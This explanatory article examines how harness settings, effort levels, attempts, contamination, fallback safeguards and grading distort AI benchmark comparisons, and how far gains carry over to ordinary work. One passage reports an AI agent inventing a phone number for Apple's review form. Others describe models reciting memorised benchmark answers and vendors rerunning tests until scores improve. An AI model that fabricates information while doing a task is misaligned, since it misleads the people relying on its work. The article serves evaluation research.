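In a command-line test such as Terminal-Bench, the harness runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the output and controls how much of the session the model can still see. Changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 74.6% to 82.7%. That 8.1-point gain is larger than the 5.3-point gap between the highest and lowest of the four models in the June comparison, which used Opus 4.8's higher score. If the comparison had used the lower score, Opus 4.8 would have trailed each of the other models by at least eight points, and the newer Fable 5 would have looked like a much bigger advance.

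The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a model has to work out by trial and error what its moves do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so a model can finish a game and still get less than full marks. ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The official scores come from a separate, semi-private set.

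In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. This puzzled OpenAI, since the same model had finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to two features of ARC Prize's harness:

- The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh on each turn.
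- Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. In a game without instructions, those are the moves from which the model learned the rules.

OpenAI replaced them with two settings from its own API. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier thinking in the conversation. Compaction summarizes a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens, partly because it no longer had to rethink the game before each move.

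When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways. Its Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of every run on the semi-private games, including runs with the reasoning effort set to none:

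| Effort level | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

At every effort level, Astra scored higher and cost less to run in the adapter than in the Standard harness. With no reasoning effort in the adapter, it scored 34 points higher than it did at max effort in the Standard harness. Changing the effort level moved the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only 3 in the adapter, so the effect of one setting can depend heavily on another. The max-effort run was the cheapest in the Standard harness, probably because more reasoning led to fewer wasted moves.

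The published 99.9% comes from the run at high effort. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's embargoed draft for journalists had 98.6%, which is ARC Prize's figure for max effort. Between the draft and the final post, OpenAI appears to have applied its rule of reporting the highest score at any effort level.

### Which ARC-AGI-3 score is the fair one

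ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it is the same for every company, so a difference in score reflects a difference between models. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with a minimal interface, deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI replies that it neither trains nor deploys its models to work that way. ChatGPT and Codex keep the model's reasoning and compact long conversations, and developers can do the same through the API.

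François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out any harness "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allows general settings that all API customers can use. He concedes that companies may then run under different settings, which he finds acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

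TNW objects that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. That is a weak objection, since OpenAI's customers get the settings too, as TNW itself acknowledges. A much stronger one is that OpenAI's table puts Astra's adapter score of 99.9% beside Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. TNW admits that it repeated this comparison in its own launch coverage. In terms of the formula above, the gain of 92.1 points splits like this:

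99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

About 40% of the headline gain therefore comes from the change in test settings. OpenAI disclosed the change of harness in a footnote, but five weeks earlier it had published evidence that these settings nearly triple Sol's score on the public games. It could have reported scores for both models under identical settings.

Either harness gives a fair comparison if both models run in it. Astra gained 54.9 points over Sol in the Standard harness and roughly 60 in OpenAI's, both very large gains. The second figure assumes a score of 38.3% for Sol, which comes from the public games, where Sol had also scored higher in the official harness.

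The choice of harness also changes the order of the models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives Standard and adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model to reach 100%, and for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but only a Standard score for Fable 5.2. The 97.7% figure for Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's *Results* and must be an adapter score, since it is so far above the Standard one.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
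|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic leads in the Standard harness and OpenAI in the adapter. The adapter scores are also saturated. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in the Standard harness but only about a tenth of a point higher in the adapter, so only the Standard harness can still separate these models. The Standard harness may partly measure how well a model takes notes, which matters only to some customers. ARC Prize's results table mixes the two kinds of score in a single ARC-AGI-3 column, with 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, so the scores in that column are not all directly comparable.

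Tools can raise scores further. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. Astra wrote small programs for each game, such as a path-finder for a maze with moving guards. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had no code interpreter. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the official test, cleared every level in a harness that Nvidia built.

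The most useful score for a customer is the one from the harness most like their own software. Someone who uses Astra in Codex already has both settings. A company that uses several vendors' models through one generic interface may be discarding the reasoning after every step without knowing it, and could get a real improvement from its current model by keeping that reasoning.

### Added instructions, limits and altered tasks

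Several other footnotes to the Astra table describe smaller changes of the same kind. For the two FrontierCode rows, OpenAI gave Astra an extra developer message, a block of standing instructions that software sends ahead of the task. The message asked the model to avoid unnecessary test files, reuse existing code and follow the project's conventions. It ended with "The goal is clean, mergeable code," and FrontierCode rewards mergeable code.

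OpenAI says the message resembles part of Codex's own instructions and that it didn't optimise the wording for the test. Codex users therefore already get similar instructions, but API customers have to add them. The footnote covers only Astra, so Sol apparently ran without the message. Astra gained 3.9 points on one of the rows and 5.8 on the other, and some of that may be due to the message. A team still using Sol could test the same few sentences in its own prompts before paying for Astra.

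Altered tasks are harder to allow for. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 95.9% to 84.3%, but readers have to open Anthropic's system card to judge whether the three modifications to Claude's test might have raised or lowered its score. OpenAI handled OSWorld 2.0 better. Anthropic had altered both the tasks and the grading, so OpenAI left out Anthropic's figures and used a score for Opus 5 that the benchmark's team had reproduced under the official settings.

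Scores can also depend on the grader. HealthBench Professional uses a model to grade answers, and OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade both Claude's and Astra's. This followed the benchmark's intended procedure, but a different grader might have scored the same answers differently.

Limits on time, turns or tokens can cut off a slow model before it finishes. OpenAI removed the six-hour limit on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, for Astra and Sol. It believes this had little effect because both models are fast. The turn limit on the newer ExploitBench mattered more, at least for Sol. But according to TNW, Sol's higher score of 11.5% came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell for that model, so customers may not be able to get that score.

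### Several attempts and repeated runs

A model usually scores higher when it gets four tries at a task instead of one. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Astra therefore leads by 32.1 points on single attempts and 30.5 points on four, but comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score would give a lead of 43.3 points.

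Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had a 55.9% chance on every task and each attempt were independent, it would solve about 96% within four (1 − 0.441⁴). Most of its failures must therefore be on tasks that it nearly always gets wrong, and more attempts won't fix those. Retrying also helps only if the successful attempt can be recognised. A benchmark has a marking program for this, but in an office a person would usually need to check all four attempts.

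*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the first ARC benchmark with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took 172 times as much computing. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that developed the benchmark, measured about 10% for the released version and suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing, a stronger harness or a different set of problems.

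Even repeating a test under the same settings can change the result. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of the Astra post and found that five metrics had changed after publication. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, while Astra's rate on a hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Two Claude scores on HealthBench Professional went up, so the changes didn't all favour OpenAI.

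OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves "benchmaxxing", and they complained that OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thinks last-minute changes are normal before a launch, but wants companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published score. If OpenAI is right about the noise, it could account for Astra's gain over Sol on a third of the comparable rows in OpenAI's own table, where the gain is less than 3 points.

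### Safeguards and fallbacks

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic put them in one column of its comparison table, though the public could use only Fable. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check each prompt for topics in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. Fable 5 never receives a flagged prompt. As with Fable 5.2, the user gets either a refusal or an answer from the fallback model, here Opus 4.8.

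On Terminal-Bench, refusals affected 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. If an evaluator counted all of those trials as failures, Fable 5 could score at most 79.1%, which is less than Opus 4.8 scored by itself in the better harness. If Opus 4.8 takes over those trials instead, roughly a fifth of the comparison is Opus 4.8 against itself, so a 10-point gain on the trials that Fable 5 did answer would appear as about 8 points overall.

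Independent evaluators had to choose between these methods, and Fable 5's rank depended on their choice. Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers, which were used on about 8% of the tasks in its index, and Fable 5 came first with 64.9. Vals AI, another evaluation firm, published scores both ways. Fable 5's score on the firm's overall index hardly changed, from 75.14% with the fallback to 74.92% with refusals counted as failures, but on GPQA Diamond it fell from 93.18% and second place to 55.56% and 94th place. The GPQA Diamond difference is about 75 of the benchmark's 198 questions, which Fable 5 refused and its fallback answered correctly.

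Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks Fable 5 completed by itself from those where Opus 4.8 took over. Finding the switches required searching a log, because the answers didn't show them. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well ahead of Opus 4.8's 15.8%. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks where Opus 4.8 took over and 22.0% overall, 1.8 points behind GPT-5.5.

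A score with the fallback reflects what people get in the Claude apps, while a score that counts refusals as failures reflects what an API customer gets without setting up a fallback. Counting only the tasks that Fable 5 finished alone comes closest to measuring its ability, but it leaves out most of the science tasks. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, which would make all three scores out of date.

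Customers can't obtain the scores a model gets without its safeguards. In OpenAI's Astra table, the Fable scores on ExploitGym and on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a screen, come from Mythos. OpenAI also ran its own model, Astra, without its normal safeguards on ExploitBench, where it scored 100%, but the released Astra refuses to write working exploits. A security team that bought Astra at launch because of that score wouldn't have gotten that performance, at least until OpenAI widened access for defenders.

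### Successive versions of a composite index

A model's score on a composite index also depends on the version of the index. Astra's launch score of 61.2 came from version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 a day later, with harder tasks and more private test sets. By November the index had reached version 5.0.1, and Astra's score was 57.

GPT-6.2 Astra's gain is five points when both models are tested on the same version, but comparing its November score of 62 with September's 61.2 makes the gain look smaller than one point. Mixing versions can also exaggerate a difference between companies. Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June but 62.1 on version 4.1.1, so its lead over Astra's September score of 61.2 was 3.7 points with the June figure and 0.9 with the one from the matching version.

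Two models can also have nearly the same composite score, as Astra and Sol did at launch, but very different scores on individual tests. TNW reports that Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' knowledge benchmark was 51%, against 92% for Sol, and that its rating for long office projects rose by about 80 Elo points. Astra's rating on a test of economically valuable tasks fell by about the same amount, and it also did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. A bank choosing a model for customer support should go by the banking support result rather than the composite score.

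### What two scores must have in common

Before subtracting one score from another, a reader needs the following details for both:

- the exact model, including whether it ran with the safeguards that customers get
- the version of the benchmark or index, and whether the tasks were public, private or a subset
- the effort level, or a statement that each score is the best of several levels
- the harness and tools, including whether the model kept its earlier reasoning
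- any added instructions, and any limit on time, turns or tokens
- the grader, and any change to the tasks or the marking
- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score is an average or a maximum
- the treatment of refusals, fallback answers and tasks that failed to run

Vendors rarely report all of these settings. When one is missing, the best substitute is usually a comparison by an outside evaluator that ran both models itself, since it normally uses the same benchmark version and scoring rules for each. Its harness may still be quite different from the customer's.

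## Why a gain on a benchmark may not appear in ordinary work

A new model can score 20 points higher than the earlier one when a vendor runs both under identical settings. It does solve more of the benchmark's tasks, but a user may still notice no difference. The new model may be reproducing answers from its training data, or may have improved only at that type of task. The grader may accept work that the user would send back. The earlier model may also have already done most of the user's work well.

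The best evidence comes from coding, where researchers can check a model's work fairly easily, but the same problems affect other kinds of work.

### Test answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of contamination. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue description and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of code changes), which the benchmark checks with hidden tests. The original fixes are public because the projects are, and vendors collect much of their training text from the same public sources.

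OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about what they remembered of the tasks. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact wording of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

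This kind of memory can raise a score. The hidden tests for one task require a setting called edit_only, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that Django, a toolkit for building websites, had added such a setting around version 4.1. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

OpenAI also asked engineers to review 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. Yet Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% in June, so if Anthropic ran all 500 tasks, the model must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones. Some of these passes may be good guesses, but memory very likely played a part.

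Contamination exaggerates a gain only if the new model has memorized more of the benchmark's answers than the earlier one. That is likely, because newer models usually have later training data, which includes more public discussion of the answers. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points come from memorization, so readers can't subtract them.

OpenAI recommended that other developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where its checks had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, but it has since withdrawn that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that top scores on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When OpenAI audited the tasks, AI agents and researchers found 200 of them broken, and software engineers found 249 in a separate review. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken, which is probably why the GPT-6 Astra table has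 no row for SWE-bench Pro.

### Practising for the test

A model can also improve on a test by practising on many similar tasks, even if it has never seen the answers. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for training. A program marks each attempt, and the training process reinforces whatever earned a good mark. Harbor, a leading platform for testing models, is also a platform for training them.

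Training a model on benchmark-style tasks is useful if the skill extends to other work. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They compared each of seven publicly available models that developers had trained on SWE-bench-style tasks with the open model it was built from. All seven had gained between 13.4 and 33.2 points on SWE-bench Verified.

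The researchers then gave the models four other coding tests. Three used the code of Django, which supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models had to write a function from a description, complete a half-written function, or find and repair a broken one. The last test was LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. If the training had taught general skill with code, or even just with Django's code, it should have helped here. The table shows each model's change in points:

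| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Write | Complete | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
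| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

The models got worse in 18 of the 28 comparisons. Six of the seven became worse at repairs, which is the most surprising result because SWE-bench is largely about fixing faulty code. SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B sometimes ignored the instructions, which may explain some of the largest drops. Each score comes from a single run, so a change of a point or two means little.

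Shibaev and colleagues also trained six models, each on one of the three Django tasks. All six improved at the task they were trained on, but they got worse in 13 of 18 comparisons on the other tests. One model's score for completing functions rose from 60.2% to 74.7%, while its score for repairs fell from 47.4% to 24.5%.

The models in the study were small and narrowly trained. Large vendors train on a huge variety of tasks and usually report gains in many fields at once, which the researchers accept as stronger evidence of general improvement. The study is therefore a good reason to distrust a gain that appears only on one benchmark or a few similar ones, but not to dismiss a vendor's whole table.

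### Code that passes the tests and still needs rewriting

Hidden tests check whether code works. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else intact. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and accepting it is called merging.)

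Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, including 265 that had passed the tests, and 47 patches written by people that the projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the patches written by people. Maintainers can be strict, and they disagree with each other.

METR therefore divides each model's result by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time gets a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Before the adjustment, the models' merge rates were a third to a half of their test scores. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

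This shows that SWE-bench scores overstate how much finished work a model produces. Someone choosing between two models needs to know whether a higher score still means more finished work, and the evidence on that is much weaker. Merge rates improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is only marginally significant and mostly disappears when METR counts only models that were the best available at release.

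A buyer can learn more from the individual upgrades than from the trend. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches because many of the extra passes were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed only three more tasks than Opus 4, but its improvement was mostly in code quality, which the maintainers cared about.

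METR doesn't conclude that the models can't produce mergeable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The newest of the five models is now more than a year old.

### Benchmarks that grade like a reviewer

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built FrontierCode to address this problem. The benchmark appears in several of the release tables above. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) cite METR's research as one of their reasons for building it. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each one.

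The maintainers divide the marking criteria for each task into blockers, which would stop them from merging a patch, and lesser points such as style. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets. If a model writes its own tests, FrontierCode runs them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. Another check limits which files the patch may touch. A language model judges qualities that are hard to test, such as whether the code suits the project.

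One FrontierCode task requires the model to send every warning message in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and the remaining lines by the old route. An ordinary test would pass this code because the output looks the same, but FrontierCode counts the error as a blocker. If someone later changes where the function sends its messages, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another.

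The current version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more emphasis on thoroughness, which means doing what a good programmer would do without being told. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, the model should fix both. Scores also differ more between models on the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Gemini 4 Argon by 7.1 points on version 1.1 (54.6% to 47.5%) and by 19.2 points on version 2.0 (45.5% to 26.3%). A buyer who looked only at the older version would have underestimated the gap, at least for work of this kind.

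FrontierCode has its own weaknesses. Cognition, which has a commercial interest in coding agents, keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check them. The tasks come from open-source projects, whose standards may differ from those of a company's own code. Contamination is still possible with private tasks, since a model might look up the real fix online while it works. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition gives a zero to any run it flags for this.

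### Tidy tasks and messy ones

Benchmark tasks tend to be much clearer than real requests. Cognition quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 in which the model has to replace part of a Python library with code at least 5,000 times as fast. The task is hard, but the prompt lists the awkward cases to handle and the features to leave out, and explains how the hidden checker works. In an office, someone is more likely to ask for "the usual report, but shorter", and the model has to work out which report, how short and for whom.

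Kapoor and colleagues argue that this difference can mislead in both directions. Benchmarks overstate ability because they leave out vague instructions and unpredictable surroundings. Benchmarks understate it when a capable model fails for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out of a website), or when the evaluators can't afford to let it work for long. The researchers recommend adding "open-world evaluations", in which a model attempts a few long, realistic tasks, people help it past irrelevant obstacles, and experts read the record of what it did.

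In their first experiment, they asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, and the app is now available to the public. The agent needed help once, which was avoidable, because it forgot where it had stored some login details. The project cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went to building the app and the rest to repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's review form.

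A conventional coding benchmark would have measured only the $25 part. It would have missed the agent's success with Apple's forms and approval process. It would also have missed the wasted money and the false phone number, either of which could matter more to a business than the quality of the code.

However, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world evaluations can't rank models. With only one or two runs of each task, luck may affect the results more than the choice of model. Someone choosing between an earlier model and a new one can use these evaluations to learn what problems to look for, but still needs a comparison on more tasks.

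### Better on average, but no more consistent

A benchmark score is an average, and two models with the same average can be very different to work with. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure one of the differences, consistency, by giving a model each task several times. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the model's consistency on that task is

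(2*p* − 1)²

and its overall consistency is the average over all the tasks. A task that the model always passes or always fails counts as 1, and a task that it passes half the time counts as 0.

Suppose model A does 16 out of 20 weekly jobs correctly every time and always fails the other four. Its accuracy is 80% and its consistency is 1. Model B has a 90% chance of success on every job, so its accuracy is 90% and its consistency is 0.64 (0.8²). B would score higher on a benchmark. But A's user soon learns to do the four difficult jobs by hand and can trust A with the other 16. B's user has to check all 20, since B has only a 12% chance of getting them all right (0.9²⁰).

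Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the model handles customer service requests such as refunds and changes to airline bookings. GAIA has more open-ended questions that require browsing the web and working with files. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but overall reliability, which combines consistency with several other measures, improved only slightly.

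Newer models broke the rules of the customer service test much less often, and their stated confidence better predicted how often they were right. But models that could solve a task still often failed it on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. A user who has carefully worded prompts for the earlier model has some reason to worry about this sensitivity to wording when switching.

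The study covers only two benchmarks, one with just 26 usable tasks, and uses a single harness for each. A better harness might well make the same models more consistent. Even so, a release table that gives only average scores doesn't show how consistent a model is.

An average score also hides which tasks a model fails. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out in *On the Measure of a Model* that two models can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. An office would much prefer the second, because few people check easy work, as the insurer with the claim letters found.

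### When the hard tasks are rare

Vendors prefer to show benchmarks on which the earlier model did badly, because those leave more room to improve. But people mostly use the earlier model for things it does well. A large gain on hard tasks can therefore be almost nothing when averaged over a month's work.

Consider an invented accounting firm that gives a model 1,000 tasks a month:

| Kind of task | Tasks per month | Earlier model | New model |
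|---|---|---|---|
| Routine emails, summaries and reformatting | 700 | 99% | 99% |
| Client reports from supplied figures | 250 | 94% | 94% |
| Difficult tax questions | 50 | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 94.8% | 95.8% |

The overall gain is each group's gain multiplied by its share of the work:

0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.05 × 20 = 1 point

The firm gets ten more correct results each month, or about one every two working days. If ten people share the work, each sees one extra success a month. Chance alone would typically move the firm's monthly total by about six either way, so the staff could easily miss the improvement. If the new model were also four points worse on client reports, it would get ten fewer correct results there, which would cancel the gain.

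The calculation treats all tasks as equally valuable, which understates the new model's benefit. If an accountant needs four hours to answer each tax question that the model gets wrong, ten more correct answers a month save 40 hours, while a perfect summary of a short email may save two minutes. The firm might also have stopped giving the earlier model hard questions because it got so many wrong. If the new model is good enough for people to trust it with those questions, they will ask it more of them, and the gain will grow.

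Both effects depend on whether the firm changes how it works. An employee who switches to the new model but sends it the same requests as before will probably be disappointed, even if the benchmark gain was accurate.

### The case for general ability

Despite all these problems, benchmark scores do contain a lot of information. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this pattern to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their method is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and predicts the score as

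score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* determines how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

With a single number per model, the formula explains on average about 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 known scores. The ranking also broadly matches people's experience of the models. METR estimates how long a task each model can complete, measured in human working time. The combined scale predicted these estimates better than most single benchmarks did, explaining 85% of the variation against a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

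This is good evidence that a model that improves on many unrelated tests will also improve on tasks outside those tests. But the same formula shows why an ordinary user may see little of the improvement. Suppose that *a* is 3 and the new model raises *C* from 2.0 to 2.3. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.15, the score rises from 39% to 61%, a gain of 22 points. On much easier work, with a difficulty of 1.0, it rises from 95.3% to 98.0%, a gain of 2.7 points.

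The three-point gain on easy work can still be valuable because it cuts the error rate from 4.7% to 2.0%, leaving fewer than half as many mistakes to correct. For a company that processes a million simple documents a year, this could be worth more than the 22-point gain on hard problems.

The formula is least useful for choosing between models that are nearly equal. In late 2025, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, equal to four to five months of progress at the rate of the time. Differences this small matter less than each model's particular strengths. Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests work with images. Shibaev and colleagues also accept that benchmarks can distinguish strong models from weak ones, but say problems arise when scores are close. Most decisions about whether to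 replace last quarter's model involve scores this close.

Some kinds of test also agree poorly with others. Dhar and colleagues found that models' scores on the ARC puzzle benchmarks followed quite different patterns from users' votes and from results on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. A large gain on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore be a poor guide to office work.

Benchmarks can also understate what models can do, because they usually report one model's result from one attempt. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks and found that different models often solved different problems. Always picking the right model for each question would make the error rate 54% lower on average than that of the best single model. Also giving every model ten tries and recognising any correct answer would make it 82% lower.

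The 82% figure assumes a free judge that never makes a mistake, which nobody has, and by the researchers' own figures the extra attempts cost about 55 times as much as using the best model once. Several of the researchers work at Martian, which develops software for choosing between models. Still, the earlier model probably does some things better than the new one, so keeping both and dividing the work between them may be better than switching completely.

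### Which gains tend to carry over

A benchmark gain is most likely to appear in ordinary work when the user can check results the way the benchmark does. Programming against a good set of tests is the clearest example, since the company's tests check the code just as the benchmark's hidden tests do. If the model fails, it can try again until the tests pass, and nobody has to read the failed attempts. Calculations, data conversion and form filling often work similarly.

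Open-ended work such as reports, advice or designs has no such check, so vendors' scores for it depend on a substitute for the reader's opinion. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI designed for experts to grade by hand, but people commonly quote results from GDPval-AA, which uses a language model as the grader. A model can score higher with such a grader without its reports becoming more useful to a client.

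Rabanser and colleagues found similar evidence in their reliability study, with moderate reliability gains on τ-bench, where the rules are clear, and almost none on the more open-ended GAIA. They suggest that structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, but they don't rule out other causes, such as benchmark difficulty.

A program may be able to check some parts of a job but not others. The accounting firm can't write a program that decides whether a report gives a client good advice, but it can write one that compares every total in the report with the ledger and sends mismatches back to the model. With this check in place, a new model that is better with figures would save the firm time on every report. An accountant would still need to read the advice, and the release table is a much weaker guide to how a new model would perform on that part of the work.

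## What vendors' studies of real work and customer statements can show

Benchmarks are a weak guide to work that no program can check, so vendors also publish expert grades for samples of professional work, estimates of time saved, surveys, accounts of how their own staff use the model, and customer statements. Most of this evidence compares working with AI to working without it, but someone deciding on a replacement needs to know how much better the new model is than their current one.

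Suppose a proposal takes 60 minutes to write by hand, 42 minutes with the earlier model and 40 minutes with the new one. The vendor can truthfully announce that the new model saves a third of the time, but switching to it from the earlier model saves only two minutes.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that made the right comparison by randomly giving each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model extra training) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covers only one task, and its result is easy to measure, which is where benchmark gains tend to carry over anyway. Still, buyers could use this figure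 directly, which they can rarely do with published results.

Vendors' evidence usually looks more like this:

| Evidence | Who picks the tasks | Who judges | Usual comparison | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-graded samples | Experts working for the vendor | Other experts | A human professional | Follow-up questions and checking time |
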